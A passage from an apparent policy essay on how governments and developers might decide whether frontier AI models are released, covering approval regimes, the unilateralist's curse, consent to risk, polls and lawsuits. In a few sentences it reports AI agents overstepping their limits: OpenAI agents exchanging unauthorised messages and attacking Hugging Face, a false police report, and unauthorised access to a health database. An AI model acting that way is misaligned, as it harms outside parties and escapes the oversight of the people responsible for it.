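That is awkward, as Hashim's criticism of the draft bill shows, because the more a statute closes off other powers, the more it matters that its own test is wide enough. But Congress could make the new procedure the only lawful route and still let it cover dangers that are grave without being imminent. Developers would get predictability, and the government could still act early.

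However, courts move more slowly than developers release products, so a developer that wins its case after four months may find that a competitor has taken its customers. Anthropic suggests that emergency orders should expire after a set period unless a court upholds them. This addresses the problem reasonably well, because the order would lapse if the court took too long.

### Whether large companies would capture the regulator

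David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is based on fixed costs. If testing and audits cost $25 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.05%. Companies below Anthropic's proposed thresholds would pay nothing, so the burden would fall hardest on companies just above the thresholds, which are also the most likely to challenge the leaders. Paying evaluators from a common fund, financed by a levy proportional to revenue, would remove most of that disadvantage. Anthropic mentions pooled funding as an option.

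Capture can also produce weak rules. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and a large company can benefit from weak rules as well as from rules that keep others out. Sacks worries about the barriers to entry that strict rules can create. Critics of the draft bill thought it was too weak, citing the high bar it sets for the government, evaluators whom the companies may pay, and the loss of some state laws. Capture is therefore a risk whether a bill is strict or lenient with developers.

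The leaked draft is better evidence of capture than anything in the public essays, because it differed from what Anthropic had been asking for publicly. But it does not fit Sacks's version, since rules that rarely stop anyone are a poor way to exclude competitors. Capture also happens without a law, because the largest developers then write their own safety frameworks and decide whether they have complied.

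Amodei has moved away from the draft's position on state law. He now says that a federal bill should mainly set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Amodei, strongly agrees. Fifty possible regulators are harder to capture than one, but they also create more of the compliance work that burdens small companies. It is unclear whether any of this will become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

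### Small developers and open weights

A company is covered only if it meets both of Anthropic's conditions, so a startup with little revenue and a research budget of $300 million would be exempt however much computing power it used. According to Parekh, Amodei's November principles would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These limits largely address the complaint that a blocking power would crush small developers.

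Exempting small developers could also leave dangerous models uncovered. A pathogen made with a small company's model is as deadly as any other, and the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Anthropic accepts this and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would cover some small developers, who would need help paying for testing.

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. Anthropic wants the agency to consider the risk from models "as deployed", with their safeguards. A hosted model can pass because filters block the dangerous answers. If anyone can remove the filters from an open-weight model, a fair evaluator would have to judge it without them, so it would fail more often than an equally capable hosted model. The rule would favour companies that sell access to hosted models, including Anthropic, even though it would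 look neutral.

That unequal effect is justified to the extent that the danger is greater. It would be unfair if officials counted the risks of openness but ignored its benefits, such as outside research and lower prices. They could limit the damage by letting a developer offer a model through a hosted service first and publish the weights later, once defenders have had time to prepare or comparable models are available.

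### Models built abroad

An American agency cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. If the agency blocks dangerous models at home and similar ones arrive from abroad a few months later, it will have delayed the danger only briefly, at the expense of American companies' business.

The delay can still be worthwhile because defenders could use those months to fix software or improve screening for dangerous DNA orders. The United States could also bar American cloud companies from hosting a foreign model, which would reduce ordinary commercial use but do little to stop a criminal with a downloaded copy.

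Amodei thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If that lead is nine months, one 30-day review uses up about a ninth of it. If a company released three major models a year and could do nothing useful during each review, the reviews would use up a third of the lead every year. Most companies would keep working during reviews, so the real loss would be smaller, but a 90-day ban on using each new model for research would cause a larger loss.

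Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes two approaches to China, and Amodei's September essay includes both. One is to slow Chinese development with export controls on chips, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security at American companies. The other is a deal that would require both countries to test models before release, ban uses such as designing biological weapons, and limit the speed of self-improvement. The approaches conflict somewhat, because a country under heavy export controls has less reason to trust the other side. The United States would find it hard to ask China for mandatory testing without a law requiring it at home.

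### What drug approval shows about delay

Frontier developers release new models every few months, and agencies rarely act that quickly. The longest record of how regulators handle pressure to act quickly comes from medicine, where a regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a useful one.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for more data. At the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she had to object repeatedly. In 1962 Congress reversed this default, and new drugs have needed FDA approval before going on sale ever since.

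Delaying a useful drug can also kill people, but the victims seldom know that an earlier approval would have saved them. Officials are therefore blamed much more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in 1982, later wrote that his team was ready to approve it after four months, but his supervisor refused because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is one man's account, and Miller became a prominent critic of the agency, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

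In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for deadlines on reviewing new drugs. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the years of life lost to drugs that later proved unsafe was about 56,000. On those figures, the agency had been too slow before the deadlines.

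However, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, that approvals bunched up in the two months before the deadline and that drugs approved in those months later had more safety problems. FDA staff disputed the data and the journal published a correction, so the original figures should be treated with caution. Carpenter and a different group found the same pattern in a 2012 study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. The pattern may be partly because difficult drugs take longer to review and would have caused more problems anyway.

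For AI, the important choice is what happens when the review deadline passes. If the model goes on sale automatically, the developer gains by answering questions slowly, but if it stays blocked, an official who fears blame can just wait. A better rule might allow the agency one short extension, require it to publish its reasons, and then force a decision. The agency would also need enough staff to finish early, since the drug studies suggest that reviewers make worse decisions when a deadline is close.

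Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Most of that time goes to clinical trials. The FDA aims to review the finished application in about ten months, or six for priority drugs. Even six months is too long for a company that released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, so an AI agency would have to review models in weeks and start during training.

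Approving AI models differs from approving drugs in two ways, one that strengthens the case for letting a government block a release and one that weakens it. A mistaken approval would be worse, because a catastrophic model could kill people who had never used it, perhaps before anyone could react. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it when they notice. But a drug trial measures the drug's effect on patients, and nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. An AI regulator would therefore often have to refuse a model on weaker evidence than the FDA would accept, and would probably block more products that are safe.

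### Four ways to design the law

Requiring approval before release is the only design that can reliably stop a dangerous open-weight model, but it also delays every safe model it covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 models a year each wait a month and that each delay costs society $3 billion, for a total of $90 billion a year. If the benefit is preventing a $100 trillion disaster, approval would have to cut the yearly chance of one by at least 0.09 percentage points to be worth that cost. If a quick screening test cleared 27 of the models immediately, the cost would fall to $9 billion and the required cut to 0.009 points. Approval is therefore much easier to defend for a few models with dangerous abilities than for everything a large developer makes.

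A power to suspend a model after release does almost no harm when models are safe, and officials can base their decision on real use. The European Commission already has this power. Suspension suits hosted models whose dangers would appear gradually, especially if the developer starts with a small group of customers. It offers little protection against a fast attack. Officials may also hesitate to switch off a product that millions of people rely on, even if they would have blocked its release.

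Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The law would cover any company that spent more than a certain amount on AI research, and would concern how it manages risk across all its work. Banking law is broadly similar, since supervisors examine how a bank lends without approving each loan. This design handles internal use far better than a rule about releases does. An examiner reviewing OpenAI's monitoring in May 2026 might have asked about the unauthorised messages between its agents, two months before those agents attacked Hugging Face.

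Regulating companies works less well when someone has to decide whether a particular model should be released. It can also leave officials with a penalty too severe to use, because suspending all of a company's work over one model would hurt many customers who had nothing to do with the problem. Anthropic's framework combines company regulation with model regulation. It covers companies based on their size, and the agency can block a company's next models until the company corrects its violation. Amodei's November version also covers training and internal use.

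Liability alone would leave every release decision to the developer, who would have to pay for any damage. Amodei rejects this and wants regulation in addition to existing liability. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient, because the incentives are misaligned. Liability is still useful for smaller harms, and it covers mistakes that no official thought to look for.

A law that combined approval with liability would have to specify whether approval protects a developer from lawsuits. The Supreme Court has ruled differently on this question for medical devices and drugs. In 2008 it held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most lawsuits under state law over the device's safety. A year later it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate. Under Anthropic's framework,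 as in the drug case, compliance with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity.

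## Whose agreement a release should need

Even a well-designed national law would let one country's agency or court decide about a risk to people everywhere. One reason to require wider agreement is that several decision-makers together may make fewer mistakes than the one most eager to go ahead would make alone. The other is that people may have a right to refuse a risk of death that someone else wants to impose on them.

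### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose five developers can each build a similar model, and all of them want only what is best for the world. Each estimates how much net good releasing it would do. If any of them can release one alone, the decision falls to the developer with the highest estimate, which is usually too high even when the average is accurate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner has often paid too much. As Armstrong (2016) suggests in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, everyone else in the auction thought the item was worth less.

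In their model, each developer's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the release would do harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer then mistakes the harmful model for a good one whenever its error is above 1, which happens about 15.9% of the time. If the five errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is

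1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ ≈ 58%

With ten developers, it would be about 82%. The same arithmetic gives the results under other rules, and the effect of each rule on a good model with a true value of +1.

| Developers who must agree | Harmful model gets out | Good model gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 58% | 99.99% |
| Three of five | 3% | 97% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

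Requiring unanimity has the opposite fault, because the most pessimistic developer then decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto that blocks a good initiative as the same problem in reverse. If harmful and good models are equally common, and releasing a harmful one is as bad as withholding a good one, then requiring all five developers to agree does exactly as badly as letting any one of them release a model alone, and a simple majority does best.

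The stakes are seldom equal, though. Suppose the developers make mistakes at the same rates, but a harmful model does more damage than a safe one does good. A simple majority is still the best of these rules until the damage is about 5 times the benefit. Four out of five is best between about 5 and 150 times, and unanimity is best beyond that. In an earlier example, a model with a 0.5% chance of a $100 trillion disaster had an expected net cost of $450 billion. That is nine times the $50 billion gained from a similar safe model, so four out of five would be the best rule.

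Developers could also reduce the problem without voting. A developer that is alone in wanting to release should consider what the others may have noticed, and require a higher estimate before releasing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under similar assumptions, two rational agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. If all five developers used a threshold of 1, the harmful model would be released 11% of the time and the good one 97% of the time.

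For this reason, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects any kind of agent. That is right in theory, but the remedy depends on every developer applying it, and a company that thinks it is unusually careful can easily justify not doing so. If one of the five ignored the remedy and released whenever its own estimate was positive, the harmful model would be released 23% of the time.

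Another objection is that unilateral action has sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. Neither reply shows that unilateral action does more harm than good overall. But the damage from mistakenly releasing a catastrophic model might not be limited, as it usually is with a mistaken leak.

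### Shared errors and open weights

The advantage of voting depends heavily on developers making independent errors. Frontier developers read the same research, hire from the same small pool and often use the same evaluators, so they could all miss the same danger. Suppose half the variance in each developer's error comes from something all five share, such as a flawed test. The harmful model is then released 41% of the time if any one developer can release it, 11% under majority rule and 1.5% under unanimity. If the whole error is shared, the chance is 16% under every rule, the same as with a single developer. A sixth voter with its own evidence would therefore help more than several who rely on the same test.

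Real developers would also make poor voters because each has a commercial reason to approve its own model and find fault with its competitors' models. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council as an example of unilateral spoiling, but accept that some of its vetoes reflect national interests.

A vote also works only if the losers comply. If one developer releases a hosted model anyway, a government can still order it to switch the model off, as happened in June 2026. If a developer releases open weights, it decides for everyone, whatever the others agreed, because the weights can't be recalled. The introduction of rabbits to Australia was similarly hard to reverse. The landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two brought there in 1859, saying that a few "could do little harm", and nobody has managed to undo it.

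This problem gets worse over time, because only a refusal to publish can be reversed. Suppose a single developer reviewed the harmful model five times, with fresh evidence and an independent chance of error each time, and published after the first favourable result. The chance of release would again be 58%. A rule for open weights therefore has to make repeated attempts harder, for example by requiring new evidence before another vote.

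It is less clear who should have a vote. One option in the paper is a majority vote among everyone able to act, but this leaves out any company that judged the technology too dangerous and never built it, which skews the vote towards release. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a case where two of the three agents able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of people affected are against. They think letting everyone affected vote might be morally better, even though most would know less than the three agents.

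### Imposing a risk of death without consent

It is wrong to play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger, even if the gun doesn't fire and the player gives the winnings to charity. If releasing a model carries a chance of killing everyone, the developer seems to be treating the whole world in a similar way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". A developer cannot answer this complaint by showing that its estimate of the risk is accurate.

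The standard objection is that ordinary life is full of such risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger people on the ground, without asking their permission. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights, and found no obvious place to draw the line. If everyone could veto every risk, nobody could drive. A universal veto is the unanimity rule again, since about 8 billion people would have to agree.

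This objection helps developers less when the risk is larger. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, which gives an average person roughly a 1 in 700 chance of dying in one over a decade. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, above 10%, is at least 70 times as high. But his estimate covers the whole industry, and one release might add only a one-in-a-million chance, well below the risk from a year of traffic. The demand for consent is therefore much more convincing against the race as a whole than against most individual releases. However, a developer that relies on this difference is using the argument from marginal risk.

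Among philosophers who think some risks are acceptable without individual consent, one explanation is that the people exposed benefit fairly. The legal scholar George Fletcher pointed out in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, whereas a pilot imposes a risk on people below who impose no such risk on the pilot. Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

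A developer could try to meet Hansson's condition. Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, but speeds up medical research enough to cut each person's chance of dying this decade by 1 in 10,000. Everyone would then be safer with the release. In practice, a cancer patient would gain far more than a healthy child, and someone who lives days from a hospital might gain nothing, though all three would face the same risk of extinction. The developer's shareholders would also make a fortune. A fair system would still be possible, but somebody would have to build it, for example by taxing AI profits to pay for healthcare.

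Another answer is democratic authorisation. A legislature can approve a nuclear power station even if some of the neighbours object. Those neighbours had an equal say in choosing the legislature, can hear its reasons, and can help elect a different one. An irreversible disaster such as human extinction would remove the last of these protections, because no voters would be left to replace the legislature.

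It is also unclear who should count as a voter. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that giving a say to everyone a decision might affect would mean giving practically everyone in the world a say in practically everything. That seems about right for a model that might kill anyone on Earth, though it sounds absurd for a bypass or a school budget. The US Congress represents only about 4% of the people such a model might kill.

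Compensation is the weakest of the replies. Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others if they compensated anyone they harmed, but noted that people who had been afraid but escaped unhurt would get nothing. Nobody can compensate the dead. A developer could in principle pay people in advance. Suppose everyone accepted $1,000 for bearing a 0.01% chance of death. That is slightly less than American regulators' usual figures imply, but a release with that chance of killing everyone would still cost the developer about $8 trillion. Compensation makes more sense for disasters that most people would survive, such as a large cyberattack.

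Fair benefit and democratic authorisation work better together. A majority can vote for a risk that falls mainly on a minority, so a vote alone does not make a release fair. And if the developer calculates that a release benefits everybody, that estimate comes from the party most likely to be optimistic.

### What the public has agreed to

At present, executives mostly decide how fast AI develops. Karpf thinks that good intentions like Amodei's "are easily warped in utterly predictable ways". He predicts that Anthropic will revise Amodei's proposals for pacing the frontier whenever they hinder the company. He compares embedded evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron, and thinks evaluators who earn much less than the engineers around them will apply for engineering jobs there. Banks listen to their supervisors, he adds, because a government requires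 banks to admit them.

This is a good argument for putting government power behind the checks on a developer, but it is less useful for deciding who should replace the executives. Karpf cites a suggestion from Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for harm. But the agency would mostly do this after a release.

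The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, is more direct about the public's role. It calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. They ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, says the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures first.

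Russell's reading fits the condition about science better than the one about the public. Taken literally, the public condition would let people refuse even a system that scientists had shown to be safe. The statement also doesn't specify which public must agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or who would measure public agreement.

Opinion surveys are the obvious measure. The institute commissioned one from the consulting firm Bryson Gillette, which interviewed 2,000 American adults that autumn. In the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), technology companies came fourth among the bodies that respondents wanted to decide. The table compares that question with questions from 2026 polls by Quinnipiac University, CBS News, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*AI Topline*) and AP-NORC (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

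| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | In order: international scientific organisations, national regulators, independent scientific organisations, technology companies |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Has the government done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
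| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Is the government "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", or not? | 13% yes, 74% no |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Are AI companies and developers "trying to encourage AI’s use to" give themselves more power? | 78% yes, 22% no |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

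Americans want more regulation and distrust the companies' motives. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters. The survey found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion.

Polls show less clearly what people would accept instead. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. But Bryson Gillette lists regulating AI "like software" among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause, and governments regulate most software very lightly. Many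 respondents must have supported approaches that no government could follow at the same time.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the opposition when he claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted development as fast as possible, even people who were unsure or content to let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

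The results of later polls also depend on wording. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. About a week later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The polls are good evidence that people reject the present arrangement but poor evidence about any particular release, because the pollsters didn't describe one or ask how much risk people would tolerate for a given benefit. The polls also leave out everyone outside the United States.

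### Legislatures and citizens' assemblies

A legislature can turn such broad preferences into law, and voters can remove its members. But legislators have only a weak mandate on AI. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which both parties' supporters wanted the public to decide AI's future instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. AI still came last of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a group launched by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigns for AI regulation, so the group had no reason to understate the issue's importance. If hardly anyone votes on AI, an election result is weak evidence of what voters want done about it.

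Voters are also unsure whom to trust. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development but agreed much less about who should regulate it.

Citizens' assemblies try to find out what people would want if they had time to study a question. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred people at random, adjusting the selection to resemble the population. The members hear from experts and advocates on several sides, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed.

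In France, a citizens' assembly of 150 people made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and the government weakened many others. An assembly without power of its own depends on politicians to act on its proposals, much as an evaluator without a veto depends on a company's managers.

An assembly would be better suited to choosing the level of risk that a regulator then applies. It could not review every release itself, since five weekends is longer than many models' entire testing period. Members could consider how small the chance of a disaster must be for them to accept it in exchange for faster medical research. Experts could mislead them, and a hundred people might still choose badly. But they would have no shares in the company, and they would have heard the evidence, which survey respondents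 usually haven't.

### The lawsuit against five developers

People exposed to the risks of AI can go to court without waiting for politicians to act. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court issue orders against unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits name five such practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

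Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", Musk's warning of "civilization destruction" and the passage in Anthropic's prospectus about uninsurable harm. It also cites the summer's incidents, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The incidents seem more useful in court than the forecasts, because a judge can establish what an AI agent did to a database but can hardly test a chief executive's guess about catastrophe.

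The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission. That is probably why the nonprofits say that AI risks forced them to divert resources from other work, as *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports. They also allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, which is close to California's definition of a nuisance.

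A total freeze seems unlikely. California courts sometimes decline cases under this law that would require them to make complex economic policy, and few requests fit that description better. A judge could more easily order the companies to keep their agents out of other people's computers. A freeze also raises a democratic objection, because it would affect users and patients all over the world, while San Francisco's voters alone elect this court's judges and nobody elected the four nonprofits.

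The suit could help the public even if it fails, because the companies might have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the only reason outsiders know that the company's safety committee twice asked for a release to be delayed. But the suit may also make executives less candid about danger.

### Agreement between countries

National approval would recreate the unilateralist's curse among countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that where no international law applies, the country that views an initiative most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If five countries each had a careful regulator with the errors in the earlier example, and approval from any one of them were enough, the harmful model would still be released 58% of the time.

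Two leaders called for international agreement in late November 2026. According to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham's office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

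Both proposals are at an early stage, and neither specifies who could stop a release. Disclosure and independent checks would still help with shared errors, because regulators in different countries could compare separate tests. A common rule that humans must keep control would help less unless governments agreed on how to tell when a developer had broken it.

Scientists have managed something like this before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But relatively few laboratories could do the research, and no trillion-dollar companies depended on it.

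A binding treaty would need a voting rule, and the same arithmetic applies to countries as to the five developers. If every member had a veto, the treaty would block many good models, and a government could use its veto to hold back a rival's industry. Majority voting avoids this, but powerful countries dislike being bound by decisions they oppose. American voters are divided even on whether to cooperate. In a May 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries and 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently.

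Bostrom and colleagues suggest that countries might reasonably exclude from a vote any country that wants to take part but intends to go ahead whatever the result, since it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own. The United States and China are the countries best able to ignore a vote on frontier AI, and a treaty that left out either one would not cover the developers there.
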